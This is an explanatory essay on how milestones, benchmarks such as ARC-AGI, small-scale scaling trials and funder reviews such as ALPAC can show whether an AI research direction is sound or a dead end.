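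The coffee test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A robot has to knock at a stranger's door, explain itself, find everything it needs and serve the coffee in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without errors. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none got any laundry into a washing machine, and that in 90 trials with a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

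The robots' control software may account for part of the trouble. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the same model stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with improved software. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A robot's failure on the coffee test is therefore weak evidence against the language model that controls it, until someone has tried better control software.

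Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the paid-work scenario in 2005. He wanted one system that people could teach thousands of different jobs, rather than a separate program for each. Language models now do a good deal of office work. According to OpenAI's figure in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company's latest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. That level of reliability is useful but still some way short of what an office job requires, and a system that cannot load a dishwasher also cannot do most manual work.

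Passing several milestones is stronger evidence than passing one. If all seven had the pass rates of the easy milestone above (90% and 60%), and the results were independent, a system that passed every one would have a 65% chance of being sound. This is nearly as high as the chance after one pass on the hard milestone. But a developer could write seven narrow programs and add a few lines of code to choose between them, and then the results would not be independent. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that picks a piece of code for each case.

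To guard against this, they preferred broad families of tasks in settings the developers could not know in advance, such as any preschool rather than one particular preschool. They also included many tasks that require learning, so that even a bundle of separate programs would have to contain programs that learn. They thought the coffee test would be especially hard to cheat, because the easiest way to pass it would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general.

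Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well on half of their competency areas, in several scenarios, would have made very substantial progress towards general AI, and that one that did well on 90% would have almost reached it. This assumes that a system's abilities grow roughly in step with how much of it is finished.

### Tricky cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, one of the workshop's organisers, had already published a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) discussed four tests (coffee, stories, the reading curriculum and video games) that closely match the workshop's scenarios. For each test, some researchers thought it captured the core of general intelligence, while others expected a narrow program to pass it. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to find out who was right except to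 have many people try very hard for a long time.

The first step in their explanation is cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence depends on several components working together. If a general AI needs ten components, it would be badly impaired with only eight and might hardly be able to do anything with six.

The second step, which makes the synergy "tricky", is their assumption that for any given task, some simple narrow program does better than those six components. They found this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they had noticed in their own system, OpenCog. If they are right, narrow programs will beat a partly built general AI on every intermediate test. Two thirds of a brain may not be much use either, so they concluded that developers need not worry much about getting impressive intermediate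 results.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 research directions are sound and the other 900 lead only to narrow systems. If partly built systems from sound directions pass a milestone 30% of the time and narrow systems pass it 60% of the time, 30 sound directions and 540 narrow ones pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a direction is sound from 10% to about 5%, and a failure raises it to about 16%.

The obvious objection is that this argument protects any project from being judged a failure. A team whose system fails every test can reply that the missing components have not arrived yet, and it can dismiss a rival's success as a narrow trick. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to avoid testing, and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test to show to sceptics and funders. There is no reason to doubt this, but their sincerity does not help a funder, because a team on a dead end could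 be equally sincere.

The calculation also compares the wrong groups for most decisions. A funder can usually see whether a team has built a narrow program for the test or is attempting a general design. It is harder to tell sound general designs from unsound ones when both are half finished. If the unsound ones pass 20% of the time and the sound ones 30%, a pass raises the chance that a design is sound from 10% to 14%, and a failure lowers it to 9%. So even if Goertzel and Wigmore are right about synergy, a failed milestone is evidence against a general design, though too weak to justify stopping.

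Readers of the essay proposed several solutions. Russell Wallace suggested a compound test made of many different tasks, since performance on a single task reveals little about generality. Goertzel replied that someone would have to decide how much each task counts, and different weights would favour different systems. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills, so that a coffee-making robot would count only if it had gradually learned to make coffee. Goertzel thought a developer could fake this by building in the finished skills and having the program reveal them gradually.

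A team that relies on the synergy argument could still set tests that it might fail. It could say which components are missing and what the system should be able to do once the last one is in place. If the last component arrives and nothing improves, the team can no longer blame missing components. It could also remove two components from any version that works and check whether performance collapses, as the argument implies. Goertzel and Wigmore admitted that they had proved nothing, but positive results from such tests would give their hypothesis some support.

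### The General AI Challenge

The first round of GoodAI's General AI Challenge, held in 2017, tested learning. It ran in CommAI-env, the rival to GoodAI's own School for AI. Participants received a set of practice tasks and programmed an agent that exchanged bytes with the environment and got feedback on its answers.

GoodAI guarded against narrow systems by measuring how efficiently an agent learned unfamiliar tasks, rather than how well it did on familiar ones. It wanted agents that used the skills they had already learned to pick up new ones faster. A program that had only stored the answers to the practice tasks would gain nothing from them. The jury could also refuse to name a winner. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, it did so, and divided the $7,000 second prize among four finalists to encourage them.

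One finalist was a former astronaut with a robotics company, another a software engineer who worked on AI as a hobby, and a third a theoretical physicist. The fourth, Susumu Katayama, had spent fifteen years on inductive functional programming, in which a system works out a program from examples. A milestone that everyone fails gives almost no evidence about who is on the right path, so the result doesn't show that his direction was a dead end. For example, if a system has a 10% chance of being sound, and 95% of sound systems and 99% of narrow ones fail, then failing lowers that chance only to 9.6%.

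### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, the first of which dates from 2019, have had far more entrants. Each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to let objects fall as if pulled by gravity. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the rule changes from task to task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved all of them.

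The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly contest, guards against memorised answers by reporting record scores only on hidden tasks. It has appointed outside academics to oversee the procedure. For the second version, released in 2025, it also checked that at least two untrained members of the public had solved each task, so a system's failure cannot be explained by the task being impossible for people.

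Even when the tasks are hidden, developers can build a system that only solves this type of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a neural network with 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its developers designed it around the layout of the grids and trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one processor, and it solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation tasks. A good score on the first version is therefore weak evidence of generality today.

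The same network scored only about 17% on the second version, which was also harder for general-purpose models. eWeek reported that when the second version came out, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% on it and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. The best contest entry on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize.

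Thousands of teams have now tried hard to pass the test, which is roughly the experiment Goertzel and Wigmore thought necessary. The results don't fit their hypothesis. On the second version, general-purpose language models do much better than small networks trained only on the puzzles. The best of those networks reached about 36%, according to Faisal. Someone who denies that language models are partly built general AI can still hold the hypothesis, but would need evidence for it from some other system.

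ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade, turn-based environments with no instructions or stated goals. A player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, so trying everything at random does badly.

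The Foundation's third safeguard concerns the harness, the software that surrounds a model and passes information to and from it. A harness can contain much of its designer's knowledge about a game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a system that scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on one they did not. ARC Prize therefore excludes software built for the test from its official scores and lists such systems separately. One of these, on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, solved 100% of the public games in July 2026, while the best official score at the end of that month was about 30%.

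At launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet thought that earlier tests measured knowledge more than reasoning, and he said that rapid improvement on this one would be real progress towards general AI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came by September, less than six months later, so the low scores in March were not proof that language models could not learn unfamiliar games.

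How large the improvement was depends on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. The leading models had these scores on ARC-AGI-3 by early December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
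| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credited the harness with GPT-6 Astra's higher score. The harness explains the gap between the two columns, but not how the model reached 62.7% without it. The adapter also differs from the software in The Decoder's example because it contains nothing about the games. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning arguably brings its test conditions closer to theirs. ARC Prize still expects a general AI to manage with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

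With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had calculated these medians by testing about 500 members of the public. The number of actions is the more surprising result because ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Records of the games also show how the model won. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan several moves ahead. When ARC Prize ran it in another harness, where it could execute code, it wrote separate programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. The result looks a bit like a big switch statement, but the model wrote the narrow programs itself after encountering the game,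 whereas Adams and colleagues worried about developers writing them before the test.

A developer could still have trained its model on many games it made itself in the same style, which hidden levels cannot prevent. The games also follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general AI, and it held that view when the scores arrived, describing GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

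Each version of ARC-AGI has become less informative as more people worked on it. Narrow systems pass more often over time, so by Bayes' rule, a pass that raised an estimate from 10% to 67% in a milestone's first year may raise it much less in the fifth. The Foundation deals with this by replacing the test. For a funder, the date of a pass therefore matters, and the first few systems to pass deserve more credit than later ones.

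### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

ARC-AGI measures one broad ability, learning to solve unfamiliar problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a much wider test. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

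The examination has three stages. First, the system does a range of tasks for each faculty. Then a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives it a profile of ten scores. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each one.

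Burnell and colleagues guard against systems built to pass the tests by keeping the tasks private and having an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. They also vary the format, so that a system can't do well just by being good at, say, multiple-choice questions. Testing ten faculties also helps, since a narrow system would score high on one and low on the others. The profile reports the ten scores separately, which avoids part of Goertzel's objection to compound tests, because nobody has to decide how much weight to give memory relative to reasoning. Someone still has to weight the tasks within each faculty.

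The framework is less able to detect a big switch statement, in which specialised programs sit behind a common interface. Burnell and colleagues deliberately look at what a system can do and not at how it does it, and they want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Ten specialised programs could therefore get much the same profile as an integrated mind. Tests of the two composite faculties would detect some of these bundles, but probably not one whose developer had prepared for them. Tools raise a similar difficulty, because a system that looks up historical events on the internet shows that it can search but not that it can remember. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the human participants to have the same tools.

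A profile is more useful than a single score for exposing dead ends because it shows where a research direction is stuck. If successive systems from one direction climbed from the 60th to the 95th percentile in reasoning but stayed at the 10th in learning, researchers would know to work on learning, and the direction's defenders would have to explain why it hadn't improved. Researchers would still need another reason to think the gap was permanent.

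So far the framework is a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they found few good tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, added executive functions to this list and announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of all five.

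## Small trials and extrapolation to large scale

Milestones test systems that someone has already built. Laboratories also have to choose among ideas for systems they haven't built yet. A laboratory with a hundred ideas for training language models can't afford a hundred full-size models, so it tries each idea on small ones and extrapolates:

1. Train several models with the new idea, each using perhaps ten times as much computing as the one before, and do the same with the current method.
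2. Measure each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text that it did not see in training.
3. Fit a scaling curve to each method's losses.
4. Extend both curves to the size of the planned model, and drop the idea if it falls behind there.

A cheap trial can be worth running even if it is often wrong, as the earlier calculation with pass rates showed. How often such trials are wrong depends mostly on how performance changes with scale.

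### The power law

The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−s)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computing, counted in arithmetic operations or in multiples of the smallest trial. E is the loss that would remain however good the model became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant k is the removable loss, L − E, when C is 1, and the exponent s sets how fast that loss shrinks as C grows. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, L − E is a straight line with slope −s, which researchers extend to extrapolate to larger amounts of computing.

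Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, doubling the computing removes only 3.4% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much computing. The improvement is slow but regular. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4's final loss was accurately predicted from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing.

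Extrapolating from a regular curve can still lead to bad decisions. The 2020 curves implied that a laboratory with ten times more computing should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same computing. The researchers attributed the earlier result partly to a training schedule that did not change with the amount of text. Partly because of this detail of some small trials, laboratories spent about two years building models that were too large for their data.

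### Successive halving

Fitting a full curve for every idea wastes computing when most of the ideas are bad. Successive halving uses less on the ones that look worst. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2016) applies it to choosing the settings of learning programs. In each round, the algorithm gives every remaining candidate the same amount of computing, drops the worse half, and doubles the amount for the next round.

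Here is a run with eight invented methods. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 unit each | 2 units each | 4 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.73 (wins) |
| D | 4.10 | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| F | 4.25 | 4.09 (dropped) | |
| G | 4.40 | 4.21 (dropped) | |
| H | 4.60 (dropped) | | |
| J | 5.00 (dropped) | | |
| M | 5.30 (dropped) | | |
| B | 6.00 (dropped) | | |

Each round uses 8 units, so the run uses 24, compared with 32 for giving all eight methods the longest trial. The saving grows quickly with the number of candidates. With 64 methods, six rounds use 384 units, while giving every method the final 32-unit trial would use 2,048.

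The extra rounds helped here because D was ahead after two units and then almost stopped improving. But the algorithm reliably picks the best method only if the trials are long enough for the losses to approach their final values. It cannot detect a method that starts badly but keeps improving.

### When the curves cross

B is such a method. Suppose the losses of A and B follow these curves, with no floor, and C measured in units of the small trial:

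- A: 4·C^(−0.05)
- B: 6·C^(−0.08)

B starts 50% worse but has the larger exponent. The two are equal when C^0.03 = 6/4, which gives C = 1.5^(1/0.03), or about 740,000.

| Computing | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 4.15 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.87 |
| 740,000 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.59 | 1.37 |

Direct comparisons of the two methods will favour A until the trials are 740,000 times larger than the first one. If the laboratory's next model is 10,000 times larger than the first trial, it is right to choose A for that model. This choice becomes a false abandonment only if the laboratory, or the whole field, then stops working on B.

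The scale at which the two curves cross is very hard to estimate, so a laboratory that fits curves may still reject B, even though B's steeper slope is visible from the start. Suppose the laboratory measures both methods at 1 and 100 units and gets everything right except B's loss at 100 units, which is off by 2%. It will then place the crossing at about 130,000 or about 7 million units, depending on the direction of the error.

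Steep slopes are also easy to get by accident. A method whose settings are badly chosen for the smallest size will seem to improve fast as it grows into a size that suits them, and may then level off just behind the current method. A laboratory that kept every idea with a steep slope would keep many such methods.

A partial remedy is to vary how early candidates are dropped. Hyperband (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) extends successive halving by running it several times. Some runs start with many candidates and short trials, others with few candidates and long ones. This protects slow starters that overtake the others within the longest trial, but not those that would overtake only later.

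### How often rankings change in practice

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten network designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best design changed with size. For example, the Evolved Transformer did better than the standard transformer on practical tasks at the smallest sizes, but lost its lead as the models grew. The standard transformer scaled best overall, although it was not the best design at every size. The designs in this study are now old.

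An advantage can also shrink without reversing. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. The best ones trained a model of 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but a model of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. The researchers also thought that many earlier claims of larger speedups came from tuning the new optimizer more carefully than the old one.

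The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives an unusually open view of how researchers screen ideas with small trials. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 recorded improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors, who said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

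The optimizer Muon, an early winner in a trial on a model of 124 million parameters, later succeeded at large scale. Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, but first had to fix an instability that appeared in larger models. The small trial had identified a good idea, but not all the changes needed to use it at large scale.

An idea can also win a small trial by chance. If a laboratory tries 100 useless ideas, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1%, the best of them will look about 2.5% better than the current method. METR also had six AI models attempt the speedrun, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 proved to be noise when METR checked them carefully. Repeating the winner's trial takes little extra work and catches most of these errors.

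A laboratory learns when an idea that passed its small trials fails at full size, but the opposite error, dropping an idea that would have worked, is harder to catch. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an April 2026 note by METR, warns that the speedrun's history records only successful ideas, and that training at this size may differ substantially from training the largest models. A laboratory could estimate how often it drops ideas that would have worked by giving a few randomly chosen rejected ideas a much larger trial.

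### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a rule for choosing between methods like A and B in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation, namely search and learning, are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton described a pattern that recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. A method that relies on more computing then overtakes it. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

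In the power law, built-in knowledge gives a method a low k, which helps it in small trials, but it doesn't give the method a large exponent s. Sutton's advice amounts to favouring methods with a large s. As a rule for spotting dead ends, this means being suspicious of a direction if most of its improvement comes from what people write into it and little comes from extra computing. In the 1980s, the rule would have counted against Cyc. It would also have favoured neural networks when they were performing worse than kernel methods.

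Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still contribute their knowledge. For example, image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object looks the same in different parts of a picture. He is right, which makes the rule harder to apply. Every successful method contains some human design, so a critic has to say which parts will limit it later, and Sutton's essay gives little help with that.

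It is also not enough for a method to be general and use a lot of computing. A program that tries random programs until one behaves intelligently is as general as a method can be, but it would use any amount of computing without producing anything useful. Researchers still have to measure the exponent, which brings back the problem of estimating it from small trials. The examples also come from fields where methods of this kind won, so they can't show how many others used a lot of computing and failed.

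If the computing that a laboratory can afford doubled every two years, B would need about 39 years to overtake A. Sutton was writing about the long run, so a funder with a five-year budget could agree with him and still pay for A. Even people who accept the rule can disagree about which methods it favours, as Sutton's own doubts about language models show.

### The Hardware Lottery

Sutton treats computing as a single quantity that gets cheaper for everyone. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that it gets cheaper only for some ideas. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

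Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until graphics chips turned out to suit them. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Capsule networks, which are designed to recognise objects from their parts, may be a more recent example of poor hardware fit. They need operations that current chips and software handle slowly, so researchers found it hard to run trials large enough to compare them fairly.

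The effect on a trial can be very large. Suppose B runs at a tenth of A's speed on current chips, and the laboratory runs both methods for the same number of hours instead of the same number of operations. B then gets a tenth as much computing as A in every trial, and the crossing point moves from 740,000 to about 340 million units, although the method itself hasn't changed.

But supporters of almost any failed idea can use this explanation. Hooker shows that some sound ideas lost because of their hardware, but most ideas that lost were probably just bad, and the argument provides no way to tell the two apart. Comparing methods by arithmetic operations instead of hours helps to distinguish them. If a method also does worse per operation, better chips alone are unlikely to rescue it. If it does better per operation but worse per hour, its supporters have a specific case for different hardware,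 and a chip designer can estimate what that hardware would cost.

One could also object that a good match with hardware is a real merit, since a method that nobody can run is not much use to a laboratory today. The match also depends less on luck than it did, because neural networks succeeded and companies now design chips for them. But this strengthens Hooker's main worry, because the more closely chips fit today's successful methods, the further behind a different kind of idea will start, and the less researchers can learn from its early scores.

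### From loss to useful abilities

Laboratories care about loss because they expect a model with a lower loss to be more useful, but this inference is less reliable than extrapolating loss from small models to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier results on 46 practical tasks. Performance improved along a predictable curve on only 39% of them. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse with size, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

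The models in that study were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and many small models score no better than chance on hard tasks, so there is no trend to extrapolate until the models are larger. Average scores over many tasks are usually more predictable, but they are less useful for judging whether a method will ever produce one particular ability.

Recent models show how far loss and ability can separate. Jared Kaplan, an author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief scientist of Anthropic, compared them in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the comparison,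 gives these figures, where the index is Anthropic's version of a score that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone screening these four by loss would keep GPT-4.5 and drop o3, which was clearly more capable. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4.5, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning and GPT-4.5 might have gained as much from it. Screening is difficult in practice for the same reason. Researchers can't tell from a small pretraining trial what a later stage of training will add, and in 2024 and 2025 that later stage produced most of OpenAI's progress.

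### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports its models' losses on its own code. The log-perplexity, or loss per token (a word or piece of a word), was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

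Most of the fall in pretraining loss came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 7.1 times as fast afterwards, by 0.156 a year. Anyone who extended the earlier line in January 2026 would have expected a further fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes less than eight months.

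This was a failure of a trend over time, not necessarily of a scaling curve. A scaling curve relates loss to computing, and OpenAI did not publish how much computing each model used. If computing grew at a steady rate, yearly improvements would slowly get smaller under a power law, so steady growth would not explain the acceleration. The cause could be a sudden increase in computing, better methods that shift the whole curve, or both. Pachocki mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI systems that automate research.

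A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic version of this. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of ordinary research and the computing power it had left unused all at once. The steep line would then be mainly catch-up and should flatten again. The explanation fits the dates well, but testing it would require the computing figures, which would show whether the new models lie on the old curve or below it.

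In late 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that scaling was dead, and GPT-4.5's disappointing release in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. GPT-5 then used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that growth in model size had paused because companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models and were short of chips. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the next full step in size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months.

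The pause explanation has held up much better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the new record as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not reached a limit. The people who declared scaling dead had seen a real stall, but it was weak evidence of a limit because, as with the flat results of the 1980s, few developers had tried using much more computing power.

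Some of the flat stretch may also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes a concern that the record does not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide real progress. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But thezvi doubts that this explains the acceleration, and such a large fall would be hard to produce that way.

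Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. The fourth, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line throughout. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but two broad capability indices did not accelerate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from a long chain of reasoning.

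Pachocki expects new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be, and says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. The forecast is harder still because the floor is unknown. If the floor for this code is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the removable loss; if it is 0.6, the fall removed almost half. Close to the floor, the curve will flatten even while the models keep improving, and on a graph of loss alone that would look the same as a dead end.

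## Reviews and decisions by funders

When a direction's results go flat, the people who pay for it have to decide whether to go on paying. They often appoint someone to review the work and advise them. What the reviewer concludes depends heavily on four choices, most of which the funder makes before the review begins:

- Who judges. Specialists know the work but have a stake in it, while outsiders are more independent but can misunderstand what they read.
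- Which evidence counts. A reviewer can test the systems, work out what they cost, read papers or interview researchers.
- Which promise the researchers have to keep. The same work can fail as a product and succeed as science.
- What a negative verdict stops. It may end one project, or most of the research on a subject in a whole country.

A funder can sensibly stop paying for a sound research direction, for example because the results would come too late to be useful. A negative review therefore doesn't establish that the direction is a dead end, though people often remember it that way. Cutting the funding also stops some of the work that might have proved the reviewer wrong.

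| Direction | Dates | Money | Who judged it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in the US | Report in 1966 | About $20 million in ten years | A committee of scientists | Most government funding ended |
| AI in Britain | Report in 1972, published in 1973 | £491.40 for the review itself | One mathematician | Funding collapsed for almost a decade |
| Fifth Generation project in Japan | 1982–1992 | About ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) | The ministry that paid for it, with its advisers | Ran to the end of its plan |
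| Cyc in the US | From 1984 | About $200 million over four decades | A series of sponsors and customers | Continued without a deciding test |

### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had been paying for research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

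Research on language could deserve support as science, or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. Sponsors had mostly funded machine translation for practical reasons, so *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the ALPAC committee, judged it mainly as a way of supplying government readers with English versions of foreign documents.

There was no shortage of translations. The government spent about $13 million a year on them, and its Joint Publications Research Service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month.

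John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, tested the quality of six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by computers. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing which translation a sentence came from. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study.

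ALPAC then asked whether poor translations might be worth having because they were cheap. Unedited machine output cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $21.60 from the Joint Publications Research Service, but people took twice as long to read it. With readers' time at $10 an hour, and 0.16 hours to read the machine version against 0.08 for the human one, the saving for N readers was:

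21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80 × N dollars

The machine saved money when a translation had up to 17 readers and lost money when it had more. One agency sent about 90% of its translations to 175 people, which by this formula meant a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

This calculation assumes that everyone who received a translation read all of it. If only one in ten did, the 175 recipients would include about 17.5 readers, and the machine would roughly break even. ALPAC suspected that some translations went unread and recommended a study of this. It had a stronger case against edited machine output, for which the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words and waited 109 days on average, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

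ALPAC also printed recent machine translations next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program only had to translate a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to translate ordinary scientific text, and two of the four were still prototypes. His objection is fair if the comparison is used to measure progress. But the comparison also explains why sponsors had expected too much, because the early sentences had made the problem look nearly solved.

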